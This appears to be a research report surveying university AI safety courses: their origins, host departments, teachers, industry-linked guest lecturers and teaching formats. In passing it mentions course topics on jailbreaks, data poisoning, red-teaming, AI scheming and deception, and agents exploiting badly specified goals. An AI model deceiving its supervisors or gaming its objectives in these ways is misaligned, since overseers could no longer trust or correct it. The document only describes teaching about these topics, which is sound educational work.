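The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the most obvious possible reason for the spread of courses. A department that began planning a course that winter could have taught it by the following autumn, when Princeton's started. ChatGPT cannot have been the reason Brown started his course in Utah, because he first taught it in autumn 2022 and that term was nearly over when ChatGPT came out. But chatbots also gave teachers a familiar system to discuss, and by autumn 2023 Brown had put the ChatGPT announcement on his reading list and set homework on RLHF.

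The public warnings of 2023 are another plausible cause. Hazan's reading list included two documents from that year, the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk and OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment project, along with critics who thought the danger was exaggerated. The list shows that the warnings supplied material for the course, but not that they led to it, since a teacher who had already decided to offer one would have used them too.

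Several universities show signs of student demand. Barak made students complete a homework assignment to apply for a seat, Hazan admitted only registered students to his classes, and Stanford asked would-be auditors to write first so that the room would not overflow. It is unclear, though, whether students had asked for these courses before they existed. Demand also varies, and Oldenburg had only one registration. In a 2021 survey of Japanese students that Phan and colleagues cite, 58% gave unemployment as their main moral concern about AI, while mistakes, malicious AI and security breaches each accounted for about 3%. Opinions may have changed since ChatGPT's release.

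A subject also needs enough published work to fill a term, and by 2023 alignment had it. Of the 58 dated items on Hazan's reading list, 44 were from 2022 or 2023, including 28 from 2023. The items include news articles and company announcements as well as research papers. These dates are not conclusive, because any course on a fast-moving subject will favour recent work. Grosse's plan for his course is better evidence. He had students present papers on robustness and mechanistic interpretability, which had a solid published literature, but he had to lecture on topics that existed mainly as scattered writing on the internet. A teacher without his knowledge of the field could have run the student presentations much more easily than the lectures.

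New teachers could also borrow from earlier ones. Henderson's course description draws on Hazan's, and the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) refers students in Toronto's new mathematics course to lecture notes by Grosse, Levine and Barak. Barak gave a guest lecture in Henderson's seminar in March 2025, six months before his own course began. People working on safety education had already given their 2022 course a conventional format, partly so that universities would be more likely to teach it, according to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*. But there is no sign that any course in the table adopted it whole.

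Some of the growth may only be a change of name. In spring 2024, Niekum taught "Human-Centric Machine Learning" at UMass Amherst (*CS 690*, 2024). The course was about learning from human demonstrations, preferences and feedback, with the aim of aligning a system's goals with human values. Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026), a listing for autumn 2026, has almost the same description under the title "AI Alignment". The content may have changed as well, since Niekum's spring 2026 schedule included mechanistic interpretability, red-teaming and deception. But in a search for "alignment", the 2026 course would appear to be new, when it is partly an old course with a new title. One case is not enough to tell how common this is.

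The growth of teachable research seems the best supported of these explanations, because it affected what a teacher could do in class. It fits well with the effect of ChatGPT, which probably persuaded more teachers that the subject was worth a term. Ranking the explanations more firmly would require asking teachers when and why they first proposed their courses.

### A published scan of courses

Before designing their own course, Phan and colleagues reviewed other institutions' public syllabi and course pages. They summarised nine offerings in a table, six under the heading "Global" and three from Japan. They wanted to know how well each prepared students to recognise the ways AI systems fail, plan and carry out evaluations, and argue for remedies.

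Phan and colleagues found that the university courses outside Japan shared a common structure. Students first learned how machine learning and generative models work, then studied safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and finally designed tests or analysed failures. The Japanese offerings leaned more towards ethics and general AI literacy. The University of Tokyo's "AI and Social Justice", for example, used case discussions and design workshops to examine AI in hiring, policing and healthcare. The researchers rated most of the Japanese entries as having little or no structured technical practice.

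The scan is meant to be illustrative rather than exhaustive, and it is not a count of dedicated courses. Only three of its nine entries would meet the definition used here: Stanford's CS 120, Princeton's COS 597Q and, on the broad definition alone, Carnegie Mellon's course on trustworthy AI. Among the other entries, Berkeley's introductory course is a student-run class, known as a DeCal, and BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that offers its programmes outside universities. The MIT entry and most of the Japanese material are about ethics, and one of the Japanese entries is a set of seminars without credit.

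This weakens the comparison with Japan. Phan and colleagues chose well-known safety courses from other countries but compared them with ethics courses and a general curriculum in Japan, so a difference in technical content was almost guaranteed. They may still be right that Japan has few technical safety courses, but to show it they would have had to search Japanese and foreign universities in the same way.

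Their ratings are also inconsistent in places. They write that all the global entries scored "Yes" or "Partial–Yes" for technical practice, but their table gives "Limited" to both Princeton and MIT. They also write that students in Princeton's seminar do coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers, but the table lists only readings, presentations and a final talk. Hazan's page mentions guest talks and student presentations but, like the table, no coding projects.

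### What would a proper census require?

A census would have to start from a list of universities chosen regardless of whether they were known to teach AI safety, such as every research university in a country or a random sample. Researchers would then check each university's timetable term by term, because permanent catalogues often leave out special-topics courses. A search that follows links from famous courses will mostly find courses whose teachers know one another.

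Course titles are an unreliable guide, even with a complete timetable. Barak called his course "AI Safety" on its website, but the course evaluation report, Harvard (2025), gives its official name as "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety". A timetable that printed only the first half of that name would leave out any mention of safety or alignment. The page for another AI safety course, which began on 5 January 2026, is titled *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026). MIT's spring 2026 list includes a graduate course on cryptography and machine learning whose description covers debate protocols, robustness and alignment. A search of titles would miss it, and a reader of the description would still have to decide whether safety was its main subject.

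It is also easy to count courses that may never have run. *AI Safety Seminar* (2025) has a course number, a room and a timetable, but placeholder text where the teacher's name and e-mail address should be. It looks like a template or an exercise, and nothing confirms that anyone taught the course. Even a genuine listing proves only that a department planned to offer a course, so a careful census would ask departments which courses ran.

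The researchers would also need to see the syllabi, which teachers often keep on internal systems. Stanford put the schedule and assignments for "Aligning Superintelligence" in a shared document open to enrolled students and to auditors who asked for access. Without such details, researchers often cannot apply the narrow definition. Courses with similar titles can also differ greatly in content. Carnegie Mellon's course on trustworthy AI covers data poisoning and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), whereas Pless (2026) proposed topics such as misinformation and intellectual property in *Trustworthy AI, Spring 2026*. Ideally, two people would classify every syllabus independently and publish the cases on which they disagreed.

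The broad definition also needs a limit. Stanford's directory of AI safety courses includes "State Estimation and Filtering", "Advanced Feedback Control Design" and two courses on robot autonomy. These subjects help engineers build dependable machines, but if they all counted, a large engineering school could claim a dozen safety courses without teaching alignment.

Anyone counting the courses would first have to set some rules. MIT's alignment course has two numbers because two departments list it, and UMass Amherst's course on trustworthy AI has changed numbers once, but each is one course. Students at the Fields Institute's partner universities can take Toronto's mathematics course for free, in person or online. Because one course may serve several universities, a count of courses would understate how many students had access to one.

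Language is probably the largest source of error. Most of the courses in the table are in English-speaking countries, and Oldenburg's seminar is taught in English. The table has no entries from China, India, France or Latin America, but a search that relies mainly on English terms would probably miss a course advertised only in Chinese or Spanish.

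## Which departments host the courses?

Computer science departments host most of the known courses. At least 27 dedicated courses are on record at 20 universities and colleges, counting each course once, however often it ran. Computer science departments list 18 of them alone and two more jointly with another department.

| Host | Graduate | Undergraduate | Both or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
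| Computer science alone | 13 | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| Computer science with another department | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Data science, robotics, mathematics, or management science and engineering | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Philosophy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doctoral training centre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 6 | 2 | 27 |

Seven of the 27 courses are not in either of the earlier tables. Stanford's "Aligning Superintelligence" and Northwestern's *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment* have no known date. UC Santa Barbara lists *AI Alignment* (2026) in its Computing major, and Amherst College's *Neural Safety Net* (2025) is also an undergraduate computing course. Carnegie Mellon has a robotics seminar, and Stanford has a course on validating safety-critical systems. The computer science department at IIT Kharagpur hosts the course described in *Course Webpage for Spring Semester,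 2026*, which makes India the sixth country with a dedicated course.

Some of these placements are based on course codes. For example, the codes of the two German courses suggest that computing departments host them, but the host of the Japanese course is unclear. The boundaries between departments are also debatable, since Carnegie Mellon's robotics department is part of its School of Computer Science.

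### Does computer science really dominate?

The result does not depend much on the definition of a safety course. Eight of the 27 courses clearly meet the narrow definition, and five of those are in computer science. The other three are Oxford's course, Toronto's mathematics course and "Aligning Superintelligence", which is in management science and engineering.

Computer science would still host most of the courses if the count included those on governance, which would be the most obvious way to shift the balance. Stanford has two governance courses, and Harvard Kennedy School has one that ranges from privacy to existential risk. *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy* (Henderson, 2024) describes a fourth, at Princeton. Computer science co-hosts all of these except the Kennedy School's. With the four added, it would host 18 of the 31 courses alone and 23 alone or jointly.

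Courses that the searches missed are a bigger problem. Computer scientists often post syllabi with "AI safety" in the title on public websites, so their courses are easy to find. A philosophy course with a vague title and its readings on an internal system is much harder to find. If the searches missed ten courses in other departments and none in computer science, computer science would no longer host a majority on its own. That is possible, although the searches must have missed some computer science courses too. Computer science is very probably the most common host, but its exact share is unreliable.

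### Stanford's list of safety courses

Stanford has an unusually broad list of courses. The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a research centre in the School of Engineering, and its faculty teach the 13 courses listed in its *Executive Overview* (2026). The centre's online directory also lists a course on governance.

| Department | Courses |
|---|---|
| Computer science | Introduction to AI Safety; Artificial Intelligence: Principles and Techniques; Ethics of Artificial Intelligence; Safe and Interactive Robotics; Seminar on AI Safety |
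| Aeronautics and astronautics, with computer science | Decision Making under Uncertainty; Validation of Safety-Critical Systems; Principles of Robot Autonomy I and II |
| Aeronautics and astronautics | Navigation for Autonomous Systems; Advanced Feedback Control Design; State Estimation and Filtering |
| Psychiatry | AI's Psyche and Psych |
| Law, computer science, communication and political science | Governing Artificial Intelligence |

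Computer science hosts or co-hosts ten of the 14 courses, and aeronautics and astronautics seven. *Principles of Robot Autonomy I* also has course numbers in mechanical and electrical engineering (Schwager, 2025).

Aeronautics is well represented partly because two of the centre's three co-directors are in that department. The list also leaves out "Aligning Superintelligence", the known Stanford course most closely focused on alignment. The centre wrote the overview for companies considering membership at $50,000 to $300,000 a year and presents the courses as a source of recruits, so it had a reason to interpret "AI safety" broadly. The description of Stanford's *State Estimation and Filtering for Robotic Perception*, for instance, covers ways to work out a craft's position and motion from noisy measurements, but doesn't mention AI or safety.

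The aeronautics courses mostly treat safety as dependability. The topics in Stanford's *Navigation for Autonomous Systems* include "fault robustness and navigation integrity". Engineers working on these want a vehicle to tolerate a faulty sensor and to detect when its position estimate is unreliable.

Stanford's *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* covers what engineers should check before they deploy such a system. Students first model the system and specify a property it must have, such as keeping two aircraft at least a certain distance apart. They then learn to search simulations for failures, estimate how often failures occur, and calculate which states the system could reach.

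The frequency of failures is hard to estimate when they are rare. If two simulated aircraft collide once in ten million flights, ordinary simulation needs hundreds of millions of flights to measure the rate well. One technique on the course, importance sampling, simulates dangerous conditions far more often than they really occur, then corrects for the difference. Suppose conditions *x* have probability *p(x)* in reality and *q(x)* in the simulation. Each collision then counts as *p(x)/q(x)* and each safe flight as zero, and the average over all simulated flights estimates the true collision rate.

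This approach requires a precise definition of failure, which is much easier to write for an aircraft than for a chatbot. The introductory computer science course, CS 120, spends more time on that difficulty. According to Stanford (2025), its autumn 2025 schedule started with reward functions and human preferences, then covered data, red-teaming, interpretability and scalable oversight. It also drew on other fields, with a guest lecture by Sydney Katz, who teaches the validation course, and a discussion of mental health by two speakers from OpenAI.

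CS 120 seems to have changed departments. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* page lists a course with the same title and teacher, Max Lamparth, under the number STS 10, in Science, Technology and Society. The STS 10 description cited a need for both technical and societal progress and listed group discussions, while the CS 120 description focuses on technical challenges.

The new host may have caused the change in emphasis, or Lamparth may have moved the course because he wanted it to be more technical. He also teaches an introduction to AI governance, so the safety course would have had less need to cover that subject. SERI's page is undated, so even the order of the two versions is an inference.

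The psychiatry course starts with how AI affects the user. Stanford Brainstorm, which runs courses on innovation in mental health, introduces it with the question "How does AI make you feel?" By this standard, a chatbot that works exactly as its developers intended is still unsafe if it worsens a user's depression.

In Stanford's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, safety is something that lawmakers have to balance against innovation. The course's subjects include the European AI Act, American executive orders, and how existing laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights apply to AI. Students need no technical background.

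### Robotics, philosophy and a doctoral centre

At Carnegie Mellon, Bajcsy (2026) argues in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety* that the usual view in robotics, that a safe robot is one that does not hit anything, is too narrow outside the laboratory. A robot that moves around and handles objects should also recognise when it is unsure about a task and know not to cross caution tape.

Bajcsy's seminar combines control theory, for calculating safe actions, with machine learning, for measuring uncertainty and detecting unusual situations. When students summarise a paper, they must explain what "safety" means in it and whether the term applies to one component or to the whole system. One of her companion textbooks is *Algorithms for Validation*, which Katz wrote with Mykel Kochenderfer and others at Stanford, so the two universities' robotics teaching overlaps somewhat.

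The philosophy course from autumn 2023 gave much less time to technical methods. *I designed an AI safety course for a philosophy department*, by its teacher, Eleni Angelou, sets out a 15-week plan that ends with one week on technical alignment and one on governance. Earlier weeks covered consciousness, the singularity and whether people owe anything to future generations. One was partly about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, which would mean that a more intelligent machine would not automatically have better values.

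The plan suited the students, whose majors ranged from computer science to psychology. In *Phil 122*, Angelou (2025) describes what appears to be the same course, taught online at Queens College in New York with no prerequisites. One reader of the original plan suggested replacing some of the effective altruism material with more on technical alignment, forecasting and governance. Another thought the title, "Philosophy and The Challenge of the Future", would mislead students. Angelou replied that titles were fixed but teachers could choose the focus, and that students had seen the description before they enrolled.

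Oxford's course was a module for AIMS, a doctoral training centre whose students work on autonomous machines and intelligent systems, so Barez could expect them to know probability, optimisation and Python. In one lab they studied how agents in simple grid worlds exploit a badly specified goal or learn the wrong one. In another they used activation patching, which replaces part of a language model's internal activity to see how its output changes. They also had to write 1,500 words on one way alignment can fail. Unlike Angelou's students, who studied the assumptions behind the concern about AI, Barez's practised the methods researchers use to investigate it.

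The host department matters less than these contrasts suggest, because computer science courses also differ greatly from one another. Students in Amherst College's computer science course write safety properties in mathematical language and try to verify them, which is close to the approach in Stanford's aeronautics department. UMass Amherst's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026) is largely about security and privacy. Hazan left fairness out of his Princeton seminar because other courses covered it, but Stanford's CS 120 includes it.

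Toronto's two courses, one in computer science and the other in mathematics, also have much in common. Grosse planned in *About This Course* to spend about half of the computer science course on idealised models of powerful AI, such as perfect planners. The mathematics course, Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, includes similar material on agency, decision theory and power-seeking. A course's department is a better guide to which students it is for and what they already know than to what the teacher means by safety.

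### Elective, breadth course or requirement?

None of the 27 courses is a confirmed requirement for a whole degree. Most seem to be electives, and several have special-topics numbers, which universities often keep out of degree requirements. Oxford's module may be an exception, but Barez doesn't say whether AIMS students have to take it, only what they must do to pass.

Stanford's catalogue lists its validation course as a "completion requirement" in three cases, but each time the course is one of a set, and students may be able to complete the set without it.

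Students in the governance course who write a research paper of roughly 25 pages can move to a section that meets what SERI's page calls the "R requirement". They get this credit for writing a research paper, whatever its subject, so the requirement does not mean that Stanford makes anyone study AI governance.

There is even less evidence that safety courses count towards general education requirements. "Preventing Human Extinction" has a course number in COLLEGE, Stanford's general education programme for first-year students, but it covers several threats and is not an AI safety course. Angelou's course attracted students from many majors, but it is unclear whether it counted towards such a requirement.

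AI degrees are the most natural place for a safety requirement. Muzny and colleagues searched the websites of 569 American institutions that produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. They used a language model to help identify the degree pages, and people checked the results because about a third of the first links were wrong. They found 73 AI majors and 89 minors, and could analyse the requirements of 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors.

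Of those majors, 92% required a general AI course and 77% required machine learning. Deep learning, language processing and ethics were each compulsory in slightly more than a third. Ethics was compulsory in 25 of the majors and 21 of the minors.

Compulsory ethics courses in AI programmes may not cover safety. The philosophy department at UW-Whitewater, a public university in Wisconsin, teaches "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" as part of the university's AI programme. The course is apparently compulsory, since the programme lists it outside the electives, but its title doesn't show whether it covers safety.

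The study also doesn't rule out a safety requirement, because it had no category for safety courses, and a compulsory one would probably have been counted under ethics or "miscellaneous". At least 14 majors required a miscellaneous AI course. The study covers only programmes run by computer science units, so it provides no evidence about degrees in philosophy or public policy.

Students in these programmes are more likely to study safety as an elective than as a compulsory course. The majors set aside an average of 9.9 credits for AI electives, enough for about three courses at three credits each, although some set aside none. The minors have less room for compulsory courses, and 59 of the 87 require only one specific course.

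## Who teaches the courses?

Most of the best-documented teachers of AI safety became known for work in another subject before turning to safety. The table lists six of them, chosen because their own or their employers' pages record the posts they held.

| Teacher | Course | Main or earlier field | Academic position | Company post while teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elad Hazan | Princeton, autumn 2023 | Optimisation | Professor | Director, Google AI Princeton |
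| Roger Grosse | Toronto, winter 2024 | Training of neural networks | Associate professor | Anthropic, technical staff (probably) |
| Max Lamparth | Stanford, from autumn 2024 or earlier | Physics | Postdoctoral fellow, later research fellow | None found |
| Peter Henderson | Princeton, spring 2025 | Machine learning and law | Assistant professor | None found |
| Boaz Barak | Harvard, autumn 2025 | Complexity theory and cryptography | Professor | OpenAI, technical staff (part-time) |
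| Fazl Barez | Oxford, October 2025 | Interpretability | Senior postdoctoral research fellow | None found |

Two of the six, Hazan and Barak, worked for an AI company while they taught, and Grosse probably did too. These six may not be representative of all teachers, because they work at famous universities, where companies are likely to recruit. Company posts are also hard to count, because profiles may leave them out and many course pages have much less information about the teacher. Fields Academy, for example, gives only a name and title for Yevgeny Liokumovich, who teaches Toronto's mathematics course.

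The three teachers with company jobs also have the highest academic rank. Companies may prefer established researchers, and a professor with a secure job can more easily split their time between two employers.

### Routes into the subject

Hazan became a full professor at Princeton in 2016. Google bought a start-up he had co-founded and turned it into Google AI Princeton, which he has directed since January 2018. His CV dates his safety course to 2022–23, while *Teaching* dates it to autumn 2023. He was already directing Google AI Princeton by either date.

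His research is largely about algorithms that make a series of decisions without knowing what comes next. Researchers judge such an algorithm by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by repeating the best single decision every round. If the algorithm chooses *x*ₜ in round *t* and *f*ₜ gives the loss for that round, its regret is Σ*f*ₜ(*x*ₜ) − minₓ Σ*f*ₜ(*x*).

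The same idea applies to games. If every player in a repeated game keeps its average regret close to zero, the overall pattern of play approaches a kind of equilibrium. Whoever sets the rules can then partly predict the outcome without knowing how each player thinks. This is useful if the players are AI systems that people cannot outwit. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, Hazan wrote that competing with a superior intelligence would be very hard, but that people might be able to design mechanisms that make it aligned (Future of Life Institute's *Elad Hazan*). He included game-theoretic approaches in his course and has a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to study them.

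Barak also came from theoretical computer science. He co-wrote a textbook on computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require, with Sanjeev Arora, who had supervised Hazan's doctorate. Barak now works on alignment and safety at OpenAI while also being a professor at Harvard. His background shows more in his course's entry requirements than in its classes. He asked for proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, but one student wrote in Harvard's evaluation that the course didn't "use any real math".

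Grosse was already working in machine learning when he turned to alignment. He used to study how neural networks learn during training, mainly to make them learn faster and perform better on new data. He now applies that knowledge to alignment, which he considers the most important thing to work on. At Anthropic he works on training data attribution, a method for finding which training examples led a model to do something surprising. Researchers estimate how the model's behaviour would have changed if particular examples had counted for more or less. Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, a profile of him as a 2024 fellow, lists the Anthropic post without a start date, so he may not have held it when his course began in January 2024.

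Peter Henderson earned a law degree and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford. Princeton's page *Peter Henderson* lists his appointments in computer science, public affairs and the university's technology policy centre. When Princeton announced his appointment, Karen Rouse emphasised that he used both kinds of expertise to help federal agencies deploy algorithms responsibly. His safety course also drew on both fields. He assigned papers on jailbreaks in February and, in April, readings on antitrust law and on when an AI developer should pay for the damage its system causes.

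Lamparth and Barez were not professors when they taught their courses. Lamparth studied physics at Heidelberg and finished his doctorate in Munich in August 2023. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship shared by three Stanford centres. Three faculty members there advised him on research and teaching, and he created CS 120 (Stanford's *Max Lamparth*). When he taught it in autumn 2025, he was a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford.

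Barez was a senior postdoctoral research fellow when he taught at Oxford (the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Fazl Barez*). He had previously been a research consultant at Anthropic. He is now a senior researcher and leads a laboratory on technical safety and governance in the university's engineering department (Oxford's *Fazl Barez*). He is the only one of the six whose main field was already part of AI safety. His case suggests that a young specialist can teach the subject before holding a permanent academic post, at least in a short course for doctoral students.

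### What guest lecturers contribute

Stanford's 2018 seminar consisted almost entirely of guest talks. The recent courses use guests more selectively. The next table counts the people on the published schedules of four courses from 2025, though some of those people may not have come. "Developers" here means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Course | Sessions with guests | Guests | Guests from developers |
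|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, CS 2881R | 5 of 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Stanford, CS 120 | 6 of 18 | 7 | 3 |
| Oxford, AI Safety and Alignment | 1 of 5 days | 4 | 2 |
| Princeton, COS 598A | 3 of 12 | 3 | At least 1 |

Four of Harvard's ten guests were from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. The other two were Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, small organisations that study how AI systems might deceive the people supervising them. Barak also had a confirmed speaker from METR, which evaluates AI models, but the schedule lists no date for him.

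The real number of guests was probably higher. A few weeks into the term, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that he was teaching most of the lectures himself. After the course, his head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, wrote in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that most lectures had "relied heavily on guest lecturers". Both may be right, because more guests may have taught in the later weeks, for which the published schedule is incomplete. One student complained that Barak often let guests run the class.

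Barak acknowledged that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI, because they said yes more often and he knew from the inside who would suit the course. Aaron Scher, who commented on the post, was surprised, because he had heard of many safety programmes that attracted speakers from across the field. He recommended cold emails. Barak replied by listing seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI, including three from Anthropic.

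He also wanted each lecture to build on what students had already seen, rather than have a series of outsiders give their "canned talks". This probably made him rely more on colleagues. A teacher knows beforehand whether a colleague explains things well, and can ask them to adapt a talk to last week's class. A stranger who answers a cold email is more likely to bring an existing talk.

Teachers without Barak's position have also attracted well-known guests. Barez, then a postdoctoral fellow, had Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on his programme (Barez). Lamparth's guests at Stanford included Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Deb Raji of Berkeley. Remote talks make it easier to get such speakers. Barak expected these talks to go badly, but found they stayed interactive when the students were together in one room and he carried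 the microphone to them. Rinberg thought Barak's connections helped, but that a similar course could work well with less famous speakers.

The same people tend to appear in several courses. Carlini was on the schedules at Harvard, Stanford and Princeton, and Nanda on those at Harvard and Oxford. Barak's guest lecture in Henderson's course covered deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. He used OpenAI's models as examples. Students can therefore hear a company's account of its own safety methods even when their regular teacher has no known job at a company.

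Harvard's students mostly liked the guests, and several called them the best part of the course. The connection with industry had also attracted some of them to the course. Jay, who helped run the university's AI safety group, chose it partly because Barak was "an industry expert in AI safety" (*CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*).

### Do company ties narrow a course?

A commenter on Rinberg's report welcomed the Harvard course but thought its closeness to OpenAI was risky. OpenAI's alignment blog had said the company wanted to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The commenter considered doing so as dangerous as creating mirror-life bacteria, synthetic organisms with mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The commenter feared that courses like Harvard's would dismiss such concerns and concentrate on immediate harms that could embarrass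 AI companies.

Barak devoted the 9 October class of his Harvard course to recursive self-improvement and assigned four readings on how quickly AI might advance. A student, Joshua Qin, posted about the class four days later, according to a list of posts on the course. *Call for suggestions*, which Barak wrote when he was first planning the course, already listed misalignment, loss of control and an arms race among the ways AI could go wrong.

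But the commenter wanted students to consider whether anyone should build such systems at all, and we can't tell from the schedule whether they did. Judging by their titles, the readings for 9 October were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen, how fast it would be and how it would affect the economy. None was obviously an argument against building the systems. Barak planned to cover catastrophic risks and responsible scaling the following week. Responsible scaling allows further development only with adequate safeguards, so students probably discussed restraint, at least in a form that AI companies had accepted.

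The guest list suggests that students were more likely to hear a company's view of immediate harms than of the distant ones that worried the commenter. For the class on scheming and deception, Barak invited only Shlegeris and Hobbhahn, neither of whom worked for a developer. For the class on AI's economic effects, the only guest on the schedule was Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist. The topics included whether AI would replace workers and increase inequality, and OpenAI has an interest in how people answer those questions. The guest for the class on content policy, the rules on what models may produce, was also from OpenAI.

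Four of the eight guests from developers worked for OpenAI's competitors. This kept students from hearing only one company's opinion, but did less to protect them from assumptions that the companies share. One student wrote in Harvard's evaluation that the course took "current industry work on AI safety as gospel", although much of that work was speculative. The student wanted more time to question the speakers, and thought that publishing recordings of almost every class discouraged controversy.

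The same wording appears under several questions in the evaluation, so it is probably one person's opinion. But Rinberg's separate survey, which 21 students answered, also found a fairly strong wish for more time to challenge guests. Still, 27 of the 29 students who answered a question about controversial topics said they were comfortable expressing their views.

Another reader replied that a teacher's closeness to OpenAI need not be a problem if the teacher makes clear that working for a leading AI company is controversial, or at least that many reasonable people find these companies' conduct highly irresponsible. This reader was fairly confident that Barak had handled the matter well.

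Barak was open about his job. In a syllabus note on the potential conflict of interest, he promised that the course would discuss several companies' models and invited students with concerns to contact him, his staff or the engineering school's administration. He added that he would consider it a great success if graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors. In his September post, he said he was trying to include a range of speakers but did not yet know how well he was managing the conflict.

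But the reader's condition was stricter. The note addressed the risk that Barak would favour OpenAI over other companies, but did not mention the view that all of them are acting irresponsibly. He may have explained that view in class. Disclosure can make students sceptical, but it is useful only if they also have time for questions and someone to present the opposing case. Harvard's schedule does not list any guest as arguing against building more powerful AI.

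The same reader was less worried about teachers like Barak than about how computer science departments hire, which rarely gives the people most alarmed by AI a chance to teach. Grosse is a counterexample. While still an assistant professor, he wrote that humanity's "only hope for a good outcome" from machines smarter than people was to prepare well in advance (Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse*). Russell and Critch, who taught Berkeley's 2018 course, were also concerned about AI. Grosse's job at Anthropic shows that people with such concerns may also work for AI companies.

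The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that departments may be more willing to give a professorship to someone with a record in an established field. Before they taught safety, Hazan and Grosse had built careers in other areas of machine learning, and Barak had built his in theoretical computer science. Barez, who specialised in safety research, had a fellowship rather than a professorship, although his career stage could also explain this. The sample includes only people who did teach, so we can't tell from it how many others wanted to and were turned away.

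People without academic posts can still influence a course as guests, like Shlegeris and Hobbhahn at Harvard, or as assistants. Rinberg described himself as the most "AI safety pilled" member of Harvard's teaching staff, and most of the project groups chose to meet with him for that reason.

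## How are the courses run, and how many students take them?

Most dedicated courses use one of four formats. In a speaker seminar, students mainly listen to guests. In a research seminar, they present and criticise papers and carry out a project. A lecture course has regular homework or quizzes, and a short intensive fits lectures and laboratory work into a few days. The format affects how many students a teacher can take, but enrolment figures exist for only three of the 27 courses on record, and one of these may never have run.

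| Format | Example | Class time | Work for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker seminar | Stanford, CS 521, 2018 | 90 minutes a week | Attendance at six of eight talks |
| Research seminar | Princeton, COS 598A, 2025 | Just under three hours a week | Two debates, four reading responses, team project |
| Lecture course with assignments | UMass Amherst, CS 690S, 2026 | Two 75-minute classes a week | Reading critiques, programming, quizzes, project |
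| Short intensive with laboratory sessions | Oxford, October 2025 | Five full days | Four laboratory sessions, 1,500-word report |

### What each format asks of students

Speaker seminars require the least work from students. Sadigh's students at Stanford in 2018 only had to attend. A one-unit, pass/fail seminar there, on a subject other than AI safety, requires enrolled students to attend in person and submit a response during each lecture, while anyone else can watch a livestream. Speaker seminars are easy to expand because an extra listener adds almost no marking, but students can pass without doing any work between the talks.

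In 2023, Hazan's students at Princeton presented some of the readings. Henderson gave students a larger part in 2025 by turning the readings into debates, which counted for 35% of the grade. A panel of three to five students spent 30 to 45 minutes on each paper. One student presented it in at most eight minutes. In a full panel, two others defended it, like reviewers arguing for a conference to accept it, and two criticised it. Critics had to be specific. If they found the experiments unconvincing, for example, they had to say which experiments were missing.

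The rest of the class scored the paper before and after the debate, using a scale modelled on conference reviewing, and then saw how the scores had changed. Joie Zhang, who recommended the course in an online discussion, thought the debates helped students engage more deeply.

A project done in teams of two or three counted for half of the grade in Henderson's course. Each team first wrote a short grant proposal stating its hypothesis, the data and models it would use, and the obstacles it expected. Participation, including four written responses to readings, counted for 15%.

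Toronto's 2024 course was part research seminar and part lecture course. It had a slot of almost three hours on Monday mornings (University of Toronto, 2024). Grosse did not expect to fill the slot every week but wanted the extra time in case discussion ran over. He also planned to post homework solutions, so students probably had problems to solve as well as papers to present.

Niekum runs a more conventional lecture course at UMass Amherst. Students submit a critique of each reading the night before class, giving one strength, one weakness, a question and an idea for further work. They can skip three critiques without penalty. The critiques, programming homework and in-class quizzes are each worth 20% of the grade. The other 40% comes from a programming project that should produce about half the material needed for a conference paper.

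CS 120 at Stanford also has lectures and weekly quizzes, but it is less technically demanding. Its final project, worth a third of the grade, can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, because the students come from different backgrounds. They also review two classmates' projects. The quality of those reviews counted for a tenth of the grade in autumn 2024, according to Stanford, and a twelfth a year later.

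Generative AI makes take-home work harder to assess, since students can hand in good code without understanding it. Niekum allows AI for everything except the quizzes. He designs these so that students who have done the assignments without relying too much on AI shouldn't need to study for them. At Harvard, Barak encouraged students to use AI as much as possible and told them to expect more ambitious projects in return. His approach is closer to how researchers now work, though it is a weaker check than Niekum's on what each student knows.

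Oxford's intensive course ran from 13 to 17 October 2025. Barez scheduled three hours of lectures each morning and three hours of laboratory work each afternoon from Monday to Thursday, and guest speakers on Friday. Besides the exercises on badly specified goals and activation patching, students had a session on RLHF and a related training method, and another on policy. They wrote their reports after each day's exercises and in their own time, and had to hand them in by midnight the following Monday.

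That timetable included 24 hours of lectures and laboratory work. Harvard's 13 classes came to about 36 hours, but the courses differed more in how far apart the classes were. A Harvard student whose experiment failed could try again the next week. Barez's students had days rather than weeks, which suits prepared exercises better than open-ended research.

### Harvard, from application to poster session

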